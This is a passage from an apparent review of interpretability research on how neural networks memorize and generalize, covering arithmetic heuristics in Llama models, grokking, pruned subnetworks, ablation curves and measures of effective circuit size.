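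Nikankin and colleagues reply that these waves, called Fourier features, are only part of the mechanism, because the models also use many other features and heuristics across the four operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, and they acknowledge that the models may use this algorithm together with other methods. The helix for the sum had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

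The two explanations can be reconciled if many narrow rules read from the same representation of numbers. That would explain why removing the helix damages addition in general, while removing a heuristic mainly damages the problems it covers. This arrangement would be closer to what Bhaskar and colleagues found in BERT, where later components seemed to use shared features, than to a bag of independent rules.

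Waves alone are weak evidence of an algorithm, though. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in simple counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. The waves were stronger in an LSTM, an older kind of network, than in a comparable transformer, but a simple classifier could not use the LSTM's representation of a number to identify its last digit. The ablations of Kantamneni and Tegmark are therefore much better evidence of an algorithm than the waves are.

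Fu and colleagues also tracked a transformer with 300 million parameters through pretraining. The strength of the waves and the classifier's accuracy both rose smoothly, with no jump like the one in grokking. This agrees with the gradual growth in Pythia, but it doesn't show whether the rules or the shared representation came first.

### Arithmetic in newer models

Later studies of Llama models found more sharing of neurons across problem formats than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the heuristic-matching method to three Llama 3 models. They gave each model the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons used for all three formats. Removing this set did severe damage, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect.

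Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The heuristics may therefore apply to a narrow range of numbers but work in many kinds of text. The sufficiency result is more limited, because the researchers left the attention heads and the first half of the model intact.

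In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups that each handle a wave with a different period. Sharing neurons across these inputs is hard to explain if the model uses a separate heuristic for each kind of input.

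Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a different kind of organization, with largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. For example, copying the activity of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 changed the model's answer to the second problem from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. A heuristic about answers ending in 8 might be part of the units group. However, the groups together included about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer, so they are a much looser description than a small circuit would be.

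### Answers longer than one token

Nikankin and colleagues used only problems with single-token answers, and they caution that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues partly addressed this by testing Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 9B, which does split numbers this way, and found similar groups for each digit position.

Training experiments suggest that answer length affects which representations a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the representations differed between runs. With one training method, one run grokked and another never generalized. When the numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens, the networks consistently learned representations with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Each part of a long answer requires addition with a remainder,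 which favours this structure, while a single-token answer can be computed in other ways.

Longer answers also require carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication that represents the carry explicitly. The paper attributes the heuristics in large models to pretraining data that never required systematic carrying. However, large models seem to represent carries to some extent. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, the internal states for each answer digit split further by carry. A model could therefore use heuristics for short answers and a more general procedure for long ones.

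Ablation studies of newer models have all tested them only after training, so Pythia-6.9B still appears to be the only large language model in which anyone has ablated arithmetic heuristics across pretraining. OLMo 2, which Baeumel and colleagues tested, would be a good candidate for a repeat because it solved 99% of their three-digit additions and its developers have published its intermediate checkpoints.

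## Whether the old and new solutions use separate parts

A general circuit that replaces an older solution should use mostly separate components, while one built on the older solution should share many of them. The evidence so far is mixed. In sparse parity, the few neurons that ended up solving the task were largely inactive before the transition, whereas in BERT the same nine attention heads appeared before and after generalization. Because the two networks differ in size, task and training, comparing them can't show which of these differences explains the results. Experiments that give one network two distinguishable solutions and then look for the components behind each are more informative.

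### Two rules for forming a question

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the model has to move "does" to the front. It could use a grammatical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary. Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data.

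The rules turn "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The grammatical rule moves "does", while the word-order rule moves "doesn't" and produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" On a test set of 10,000 such sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it follows the word-order rule.

The main model had six layers with eight heads each. As in grokking, it answered the training questions correctly long before it generalized. After 300,000 steps, accuracy on the new sentences averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%.

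To find subnetworks, Ahuja and colleagues froze the weights and learned a switch for each of the 48 heads. Switching a head off set its output to zero. They applied each of three pruning objectives to a checkpoint from step 15,000, early in training.

| What pruning rewards | Accuracy on new sentences |
|---|---|
| No pruning (full model) | 30% |
| Right answers on the training data | 23% |
| Right answers on 100 of the new sentences | 100% |
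| Right answers on the training data and wrong answers on the new sentences | 0% |

The first objective compresses the model, and it removed about 80% of the heads. The second is used to find a subnetwork that follows the grammatical rule, and the third to find one that follows the word-order rule. Both searches succeeded, although the full model followed neither rule consistently. The word-order subnetwork still got 100% of ordinary test questions right.

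Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning on checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. They could first find the word-order subnetwork at around step 6,000 and the grammatical one at around step 9,000, when the full model scored only 5% on the new sentences. Apart from some spikes in the first third of training, they could still find both until the end. Two other tasks, on verb agreement, gave similar results.

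The general solution therefore existed well before it controlled the output, as in the addition network of Nanda and colleagues. But the older solution did not fade, contrary to what the replacement account predicts. One likely reason is that the word-order rule makes no mistakes on the training questions, so removing it would not reduce the training error.

Two subnetworks that follow opposite rules can still share most of their parts. Suppose a network has 12 heads. Four each add a point to the first auxiliary, three each add a point to the main verb's auxiliary, and the other five locate the auxiliaries for both groups. On a new sentence, the full network selects the first auxiliary by 4 points to 3. If two of the four heads that add to the first auxiliary are removed, the main verb's auxiliary wins by 3 points to 2, so the pruned network follows the opposite rule even though it shares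 all ten of its heads with the full network.

Ahuja and colleagues don't report how many heads their two subnetworks share. Because they pruned only attention heads, they also couldn't test whether the two rules use different MLP neurons. Their results are good evidence that the two solutions coexist, but weaker evidence that they use separate parts.

### Can pruning create what it finds?

A more basic objection to these results is that pruning may create the subnetwork it is meant to find, because choosing which parts to keep is itself a form of training. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that a large enough network with random weights contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) froze the weights of BERT and similar models and learned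 only which weights to keep. The masked models performed about as well as fine-tuned ones on eleven tasks. A mask can therefore give a model an ability it didn't show before.

Ahuja and colleagues tried all three objectives on networks with random weights, and none worked, so 48 switches are probably not enough to build either rule from scratch. The masks Zhao and colleagues used are much more flexible because they act on individual weights. But the test on random networks isn't conclusive, because a trained network contains many useful features that a random one lacks, and a mask might combine them in a way the full model never does.

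A better control is a network trained on data that contradicts one of the rules. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that only the grammatical rule gets right to the original 100,000. The model trained on this larger set generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps, and pruning no longer found a word-order subnetwork. They tried 128 combinations of pruning settings to check that poor settings weren't the reason. A subnetwork that followed the word-order rule would have scored 0% on the new sentences, but none scored below 25%, which is what random guessing among the four possible auxiliaries would give.

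The reverse experiment added 10,000 examples that only the word-order rule gets right. Pruning then found no subnetwork that did well on both the ordinary questions and the new sentences. Later in training, it found some that did better on the new sentences but very badly on ordinary questions. This check matters because a model could get the walrus sentence right by always moving the last auxiliary, without using any grammar.

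These two experiments largely answer the objection that pruning can produce either rule from any trained network. They show that the result of pruning depends on what training encouraged the network to learn. They don't show that the full model uses each subnetwork as a unit. Testing that requires removing the subnetwork and measuring how much performance drops.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image and language models on tasks that combine two simpler judgements, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether the two touch. They then learned a mask to isolate a subnetwork for one judgement, and ablated that subnetwork. In many trained models, the ablation hurt that judgement more than the other.

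Lepori and colleagues also used masks to find subnetworks in random networks that made one judgement and not the other, but ablating them did not produce the same selective damage. In a random image network, accuracy on both judgements fell to chance. A random version of a small BERT model often did better on the judgement whose subnetwork was missing. If they had tested only what the subnetworks could do alone, they might have mistaken products of the mask for parts of a working mechanism.

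They also measured overlap in one trained image network, using three masks for each judgement. For judging whether one shape was inside another, at least 96% of the weights in any of the three masks were in all three, in every layer. For judging the number of shapes, this overlap ranged from 13% to 52%. Overlap between the two judgements was 3% to 32%, and in every layer it was lower than the overlap between masks for the same judgement. Instability in the search for masks therefore can't fully explain the low overlap between the judgements.

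The same two tests would be easy to run on the question-forming model. If the grammatical rule replaced the word-order rule, removing the heads found only in the word-order subnetwork should leave the final model's accuracy on the new sentences unchanged or improve it. Removing the shared heads would show whether the grammatical rule depends on them.

### Neurons that store wrong answers

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) ranked neurons by their weights, which avoided the problem of learned masks. They trained networks to add modulo 97 on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. For 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, they replaced the right answer with a random one, which a network can only memorize.

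The main network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Without weight decay, it reached nearly 100% accuracy both on its training pairs, including the corrupted ones, and on unseen pairs, so it had memorized and generalized at the same time.

Neurons that help with modular addition have weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so Doshi and colleagues used a periodicity score to pick them out. For each list of 97 weights attached to a neuron, they found the strengths s₁ to s₉₇ of the waves that make it up and calculated:

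periodicity = (s₁⁴ + … + s₉₇⁴) ÷ (s₁² + … + s₉₇²)²

The score is 1 if all the strength is in one wave, 1/2 if two waves share it equally, and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of the two numbers and one for the possible answers, and its overall score is the average of the three lists' scores.

In the network trained without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high periodicity scores and one with low scores. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time, starting from each end of the ranking. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the corrupted answers, and its training accuracy fell towards 65%, the share of training pairs with correct labels. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, accuracy on unseen pairs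 fell, but the network kept reproducing the corrupted answers. Each group was therefore necessary for one behaviour and largely unnecessary for the other.

This is strong evidence for separate parts, but the separation was incomplete. The periodic neurons leave small errors in the scores, which the less periodic neurons help cancel. Removing the less periodic neurons therefore has two opposite effects on the loss on unseen pairs. It lowers the loss by reducing interference from memorized answers and raises it by exposing the errors. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it reflects little of the second effect.

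Weight decay changed the balance between the groups:

| Weight decay | Corrupted answers the trained network reproduces | Effect of removing the most periodic neurons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Accuracy on unseen pairs falls, corrupted answers survive |
| 5 | Some | Accuracy on unseen pairs falls, more corrupted answers return |
| 15 | Almost none | Accuracy on unseen pairs falls, few corrupted answers return |

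The middle row shows that the network had stored some corrupted answers but did not give them, because the periodic neurons had more influence on the output. The unpruned networks' scores are consistent with this. On a corrupted training pair, the scores peaked at both the true answer and the corrupted one, and weight decay raised the true answer's score relative to the corrupted one's.

With regularization, training had two stages. The network first reached high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs. Training accuracy then fell from 100% to about 65% as the network began giving the true answer even to pairs it had been trained to get wrong. The general solution replaced the memorized answers in the sense that they disappeared, but they persisted for a time after it emerged.

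The neurons that had stored corrupted answers remained after those answers disappeared. Under strong weight decay, almost all 500 neurons ended up periodic, so the ones that had stored those answers presumably changed function. In sparse parity, by contrast, the memorizing neurons died out. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the less periodic neurons in place but reduced their influence on the answer.

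These results complicate the prediction that the old and new mechanisms will share few components if one replaces the other. If the same neurons first memorize and later add, the early and late components overlap almost completely even though the mechanism has been replaced. Overlap is informative only if researchers also check whether the shared components still do the same thing.

### Memorization that depends on a general computation

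In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) also trained models on corrupted answers, but found much more sharing. One of their tasks is four-digit addition. The other uses questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data include the facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer a question it hasn't seen, the model has to identify the intermediate entity, Drew, and then look up Drew's crush. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong.

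The model learned to generalize before it memorized, the reverse of the order in grokking. In the addition task, it at first gave the correct sum even for problems with wrong training labels, reaching about 100% accuracy by step 4,000. It began to memorize the wrong labels only after step 5,000. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still solved unseen problems.

The model also kept computing correct answers to problems whose wrong labels it had memorized. When the researchers decoded the residual stream after an intermediate layer, the top prediction was the correct first digit for about 50% of these problems and the memorized one for about 10%. After the next layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. That layer seemed to overwrite a sum the model had already partly computed.

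To test whether memorization depends on the general computation, Du and colleagues removed the intermediate entity from the residual stream. They did this as follows:

1. They trained a linear classifier to identify the entity, Drew in this example, from the stream at one layer.
2. They removed the directions in the stream that the classifier used, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. They trained a new classifier on what remained and repeated the process until accuracy fell below 10%, which took no more than three rounds.
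4. They put the altered stream back into the model and measured the probability of the answer.

Removing the entity, such as Drew, substantially reduced the probability of the memorized answers, especially at layer 2. A model that had simply stored a wrong answer for each question would not need the entity. The effect was weaker than for correct answers to unseen questions, which can't be worked out without the entity.

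Du and colleagues ran two controls. One removed a random direction, and the other removed the average representation of the intermediate entities. These controls help rule out the possibility that any change to the stream would do similar damage. However, each removes only one direction, while a classifier that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20, so three rounds could remove up to 60 of the stream's 256 dimensions. Removing an equal number of random directions would be a fairer control.

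The circuit traced for general answers was often contained in the one traced for memorized answers. This is weaker evidence that the two solutions share parts than it seems, because the memorizing circuit for addition included a very large number of connections, and a circuit that contains most of the network will contain almost any smaller circuit.

In the two-step task, the important attention heads carry information about the named person and the two relationships. Ablating them severely damaged answers to unseen questions but did less damage to memorized ones. The model seems to recall a wrong answer from several cues, including the intermediate entity, so it can often still recall that answer when one cue is missing.

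For addition, the researchers compared the final model with a checkpoint from step 1,000, before memorization. One neuron responded to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000, and kept this pattern throughout. But on the mislabeled problem 3536 + 4028, where the true sum is 7564 and the training label was 6108, its activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The model had memorized an exception by suppressing the neuron's usual response. When the researchers copied the MLP activity from the earlier checkpoint into the final model, memorization dropped sharply, while performance on unseen problems hardly changed.

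This supports the idea that training reuses existing parts, but here, unlike in BERT, the general computation came first and the model built memorization on top of it. It also shows how the memorized part can be removed even when both circuits share neurons, because that part consists of small changes in the neurons' activity.

### One layer stays and another changes

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a case where the old and new solutions share only some of their parts. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each input shows two characters with their labels, then a third character of the same type as one of them. The model can find the matching character and copy its label, or it can use the label it learned for that character in training, if that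 label appears in the input. Early in training, the model mostly copied the matching character's label, but later it relied on the labels it had learned.

To locate the change, Singh and colleagues swapped layers between checkpoints. When they put the second layer from the end of training into each earlier checkpoint, the model's behaviour hardly changed, except early in training, before it had learned much. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the model's behaviour stopped changing. The switch in strategy therefore happened in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. The second layer kept finding a label and copying it to the output.

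In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain task, the general and memorizing circuits shared the first layer's main function but differed in later layers. The reusable part can therefore be at either end of a network. Swapping layers between checkpoints tests whether a part from one stage of training still works at another, which pruning can't test.

The shared layer also helped the network learn the earlier strategy. When only matching could work, networks trained from scratch learned slowly, while those given the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory learned much faster. Two strategies can therefore compete for one layer while each makes the other easier to learn through a layer they share.

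### When the parts separate

The question-forming experiments suggest that ambiguous data helps two solutions coexist, and a few exceptions may not be enough to prevent this. The disambiguating examples made up about 9% of the enlarged dataset in those experiments. Only about 0.2% of the pairs in BERT's training data contradict the heuristics, and BERT still contained subnetworks that followed them. No one appears to have varied the share of exceptions to find where the second subnetwork stops forming.

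The kinds of sentences in the training data affect what a model learns, as does the number of exceptions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that training data with clauses embedded in the middle of sentences favour grammatical rules, while simpler data favour word-order rules. Data with few distinct sentence structures encourage memorization. Between these extremes, training was unstable, and runs with different random seeds behaved differently. A subnetwork found in one run on such data may therefore be missing from another.

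Networks have to memorize wrong labels to fit them, but they don't always use separate parts to do it. Doshi and colleagues corrupted 35% of the labels and found mostly separate neurons, while Du and colleagues corrupted 2% to 10% and found extensive sharing. The number of wrong labels can't explain the difference, because Du and colleagues' main addition model had 2,000 to memorize and Doshi and colleagues' network had only about 1,650. The share of wrong labels might explain it, but depth is at least as plausible. Doshi and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, so, as with sparse parity, memorization had no intermediate answer to build on. Du and colleagues used models with at least four layers. Training the same network at both noise levels would help distinguish these explanations.

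Ahuja and colleagues found both subnetworks when they pruned models with 4, 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, but usually found neither in models with one head per layer. The one-head model nonetheless generalized slightly better than the four-head model, with about 70% accuracy against 60%. They suggest that having enough heads may be crucial for the two subnetworks to develop. The pruning method could equally explain the result. The one-head model has six heads in total, which allow only 2⁶ = 64 possible subnetworks, compared with about 280 trillion for the 48 heads of the eight-head model. Both rules could exist inside the same heads, or in different MLP neurons, and this method would not separate them.

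Evidence on whether language models use separate parts for memorization and generalization is mixed. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that manipulating certain neurons steers a model towards one or the other, and concludes that the two use separable pathways. Steering alone can't establish this, because a neuron might influence which of two answers the model gives without helping to compute either.

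*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that ordinary training leaves memorized text hard to separate from general ability, so it tried to force a separation by restricting which neurons could learn from repeated text. The resulting model generalized significantly worse than one trained normally. Removing its memorization neurons still harmed its predictions on new text, and the harm grew as training went on, because the model had come to rely on those neurons for general prediction too.

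## Whether a network depends on fewer parts as it generalizes

Merrill and colleagues found that effective size falls by orders of magnitude as a small network learns sparse parity, while Bhaskar and colleagues found that it rises as BERT begins to generalize. At face value, the fall supports the replacement account and the rise supports its two rivals. But the two groups measured effective size in different ways, and one of the differences could reverse the trend by itself.

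### Two measures of effective size

| | Sparse parity | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 1,000 neurons in one layer | 144 attention heads and 12 whole MLP layers |
| Order of removal | Smallest incoming weights first | Learned masks, averaged over three runs |
| Ablation method | Removing the neuron entirely | Replacing the output with its mean |
| What counts as a match | The same answer on every input | Accuracy within 3% of the full network's |
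| Trend | Falls to six or eight neurons | Rises on out-of-domain data, flat on in-domain data |

The definition of a match matters most. Before a parity network generalizes, it gets about half of new inputs right. A network with no neurons left also gets about half right, because it gives the same answer to every input, so it would count as a match under the BERT definition. Effective size on new inputs would then start near zero and rise to six or eight as the network generalized, even though nothing about the training had changed.

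The stricter definition avoids this problem because an empty network can't reproduce hundreds of varied guesses. Merrill and colleagues also point out that the fall appears on the training data alone. The network gets those inputs right both before and after the transition, so changing accuracy can't explain the fall there.

The closest equivalent for BERT is its in-domain data, where accuracy levels off early. Effective size stayed roughly flat there, so the conflict is between a fall and no change. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because only about 0.2% of the training pairs contradict the heuristics. A subnetwork could fail on all of those pairs and still be within 3% of the full model.

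Counting whole MLP layers could hide a fall in the number of neurons BERT depends on. If BERT came to depend on 10 neurons in each MLP layer instead of 1,000, the count would still be 12 layers. This can't explain the rise in the count on out-of-domain data, but BERT could have come to depend on more heads and fewer neurons at the same time.

Removing neurons in order of weight probably exaggerates the fall in the number of neurons needed for sparse parity. Until shortly before the transition, the neurons that end up solving the task have incoming weights of about average size. Weight is then a poor guide to which neurons matter, and the search may keep far more than the network needs. Later, the important neurons also have the largest weights, so the same search works much better. Learning a mask at each checkpoint would show how much of the fall is due to the order of removal.

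Details of the search can matter as much as these larger choices. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares an image model with pruned versions of itself. Changing the order of the training images used in the search could make a heavily pruned model's circuits appear six percentage points larger and triple the number of components they shared.

### Ablation curves during training

An ablation curve shows how accuracy falls as a researcher removes more of a network, without requiring a search for the smallest subnetwork. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of following this curve through training. They set units to zero in random order until none were left, and repeated this with ten different orders. A unit was either a neuron or a feature map, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern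 in different parts of an image. The area under the curve sums up the result, and a larger area means that the network stays accurate through more removals.

Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels shuffled, which forced the networks to memorize. These networks lost training accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that generalized best tolerated more ablation than the five that generalized worst. They suggest that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something important.

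In a network learning to classify handwritten digits, the area under the curve began to fall when training loss and test loss diverged. In a second network, trained on small photographs, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728 during training. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 192 networks trained with various settings, where the correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914.

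These networks generalized first and overfitted later, the opposite order from grokking. If the same relationship holds in a grokking network, the area should be small during memorization and grow as the network generalizes.

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in their image networks. Researchers working on language models have generally found that zero ablation does more damage. The difference may arise because many units in the image networks output zero on most inputs, so zero is a normal value for them, unlike the mean.

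### Random and targeted removal

A network that resists random removal may not resist other kinds of removal. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, also trained image classifiers on true and shuffled labels. They looked for the most important directions, or patterns of activity across many neurons, in the last layers. One method finds the directions along which activity varies most, and the other breaks activity down into patterns that are added together but never subtracted.

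Networks trained on true labels withstood random removal best, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but they were harmed most when Collins and colleagues removed the leading directions. Collins and colleagues conclude that networks that generalize are not generally robust to losing single directions.

When only the leading directions found by the additive method were kept, networks trained on true labels performed better than networks that had memorized. The leading directions were therefore both more necessary and closer to sufficient in the networks that generalized. Across 96 networks trained with different settings, the area under the curve from this test had a correlation of −0.82 with generalization error, compared with −0.61 for random ablation.

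The two results are compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a network's output depends on only six of its 1,000 neurons. If a researcher removes 100 neurons at random, each of the six has a 90% chance of remaining, so the chance that all six remain is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A memorizing network might instead spread its stored answers over 600 neurons, and the same removal would take out about 60 of them every time.

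| Neurons removed at random | Chance that all six survive | Average loss from the group of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 6 |
| 100 | 53% | 60 |
| 250 | 18% | 150 |
| 500 | 2% | 300 |

If many stored answers score only slightly higher than the alternatives, removing 60 neurons will change some of them, but removing any one neuron will make little difference. In the network with six important neurons, removing the right one can be enough to break it. In the six-neuron network that Merrill and colleagues constructed for sparse parity, removing any one neuron causes errors on one or two of the eight possible combinations of the three relevant values, which is an eighth or a quarter of all inputs.

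However, a small circuit can't explain resistance to very large random removals. With half the neurons gone, all six neurons in the circuit survive only about 2% of the time, so a network that still works at that point must have backups or spread its computation over many neurons. We therefore can't infer how many parts a network depends on from the area under a random ablation curve, because either a few essential parts or many interchangeable ones could produce a large area.

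### Generalizing with nearly every neuron

*Grokking Can Be Steered* shows both kinds of network learning the same task, addition modulo 31. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much weaker learning signals than others, and weight decay shrinks their weights. The researchers changed the training rule so that every neuron in the first layer received an equally strong signal.

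They measured how evenly the layer's outgoing weights were distributed with a participation ratio. If a₁ to aₙ are the sizes of the n neurons' outgoing weights, then:

participation = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² ÷ (n × (a₁² + … + aₙ²))

The ratio is 1 if all the neurons have equal outgoing weights and 1/n if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of neurons.

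Networks had about 154 effective neurons after ordinary training and about 254 after equalized training. Both kinds used the clock algorithm, with 99.8% and 97.6% accuracy on unseen sums. In layers of 2,048 neurons, the effective numbers were 332 and 2,046. Outgoing weights are only an indirect sign of what a neuron does, so the researchers also removed each neuron and measured the change in the right answer's score. The participation ratio of these changes was 0.42 after ordinary training and 0.80 after equalized training.

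A network can therefore generalize with nearly all its neurons in use. Networks that spread the computation more widely withstood random deletion better, but more neurons could be pruned from the concentrated ones. Switching a network to the equalized rule after it had generalized spread out its computation, and its accuracy on unseen sums stayed above 95%.

In ordinary training, the participation ratio was 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training data. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time accuracy on unseen sums reached 95%, and changed little afterwards. The equalized networks show that this dependence on fewer neurons was a side effect of the training rule. Without them, we might conclude that it made the networks generalize.

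A network can become simpler by using fewer directions without coming to depend on only a few neurons. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, most neurons followed a single frequency, but the output weights used only ten directions. But a fall in the number of directions isn't specific to generalization. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the weights, roughly the number of directions they use, generally decreased during training in every architecture it examined.

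### Trimming a circuit that already generalizes

Effective size can also fall without replacement, when a general circuit starts out larger than it needs to be and shrinks later. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) found this in a network that calculates shortest paths through a graph, a set of points joined by links of different lengths.

The network performs two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. At each step, for every point, the algorithm adds each neighbour's current distance from the start to the length of the connecting link and keeps the smallest total. The researchers trained the network on a few graphs of up to six points and tested it on hundreds of graphs of up to 200 points. They also penalized the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

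To find circuits, the researchers estimated how much each of the network's 18,240 connections affected the output, then built complete paths from input to output through the most important ones. The final circuit had only ten connections, the theoretical minimum for this network. On the test graphs, this circuit alone had an error of 0.055, slightly below the full network's 0.058. Removing the circuit raised the network's error to about 21,871.

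The full network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, but the ten connections did not work on their own until about epoch 3,000. A circuit that generalized existed at epoch 1,000, but it was much larger. With another training setup, the smallest circuit did not appear until around epoch 18,000.

The researchers conclude that the extra early connections were a necessary part of the general circuit, rather than leftovers from memorization or a heuristic. The network had generalized almost as soon as it fitted its training data, so there was no long memorizing phase that could have left them behind. Effective size can therefore fall without one solution replacing another.

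The timing of the fall helps to distinguish these possibilities:

| Task | What becomes smaller | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | The number of neurons needed to reproduce every answer | As accuracy on new inputs jumps |
| Addition modulo 31 | The effective number of neurons, by outgoing weight | Before accuracy on unseen sums reaches 95% |
| Shortest paths | The number of connections in the general circuit | After the network generalizes |

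In sparse parity, the timing is consistent with one circuit replacing another, and so is the separate finding that different neurons controlled the output before and after the transition. The timing alone would be weaker evidence, because the addition networks also came to depend on fewer parts during the same period, but for a different reason.

The penalty in the shortest-path experiments directly favors sparse weights, so circuits in other networks may shrink less or not at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a method designed to shrink circuits in language models by cutting connections and continuing training to repair the damage. Some of the resulting circuits in Gemma 3 1B had three connections, and the model's outputs stayed close to the original's. The size of a circuit evidently depends on how the network is trained as well as on what the circuit does.

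### Layers that a network can bypass

As a deep network generalizes, whole layers of heads could become unnecessary. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They used activation patching to measure how much each head influenced the answer after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

At step 1,000, when the network had memorized its training data, the influential heads were scattered across all 48 layers. By step 10,000, many heads in the middle layers had lost influence. By step 100,000, when the network generalized, the influential heads were in layers 0 to 15 and 32 to 47, and the heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect.

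Zhang and colleagues then bypassed the attention heads in particular layers, leaving the residual stream to carry information past them. Accuracy collapsed when they did this in early or late layers but hardly changed in layers 16 to 31. This supports the patching result, but it doesn't show that the network could do without those middle layers altogether, because their MLPs were still running.

The number of layers the network can bypass is also uncertain. The main analysis finds 16, while a later analysis of each layer's influence finds about 40. Both find that the middle of the network contributes little, but they differ on where the middle begins and ends.

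Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a two-layer network can learn the same arithmetic, so most of the 48 layers were surplus from the start. It isn't surprising, then, that the final solution leaves some unused. The memorizing network's use of heads throughout its depth is more informative. It fits the view that storing thousands of answers takes more of a network than computing them. But a language model has far more to compute and may have no surplus layers.

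Zhang and colleagues interpret the bypassed layers as part of a general simplification. Their estimate of the length of the shortest program that could produce the network's weights dropped sharply around the transition. The two-layer network showed the same drop, but a network trained on random labels did not. Long training alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but these results don't show that simplification caused the network to generalize.

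### Redundant and joint coding

Counting parts ignores how they share information. Several neurons may carry the same information (redundancy) or information that is available only from all of them together (synergy). Sparse parity is an example of synergy because the answer depends on the product of three values, which together determine it, while any two of them give no information about it.

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked both during grokking. They used a measure called O-information. For n variables:

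O = (n − 2) × H(all) + the sum, over the variables, of [H(that variable) − H(all the others)]

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the variables' values. Three copies of one coin toss have a total entropy of 1 bit, so O = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. If the variables are instead two separate coin tosses and a record of whether they match, any two determine the third, so the total entropy is 2 bits and O = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. O is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

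The network had 250 hidden neurons and learned addition modulo 97. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers grouped similar neurons into ten clusters, then searched for the most synergistic and most redundant combinations of clusters. With weak weight decay, redundancy was high at first and then gave way to synergy. Both later fell and rose again. Finally, as accuracy on unseen sums increased, synergy fell and redundancy rose. With stronger weight decay, the fall and recovery in the middle did not occur.

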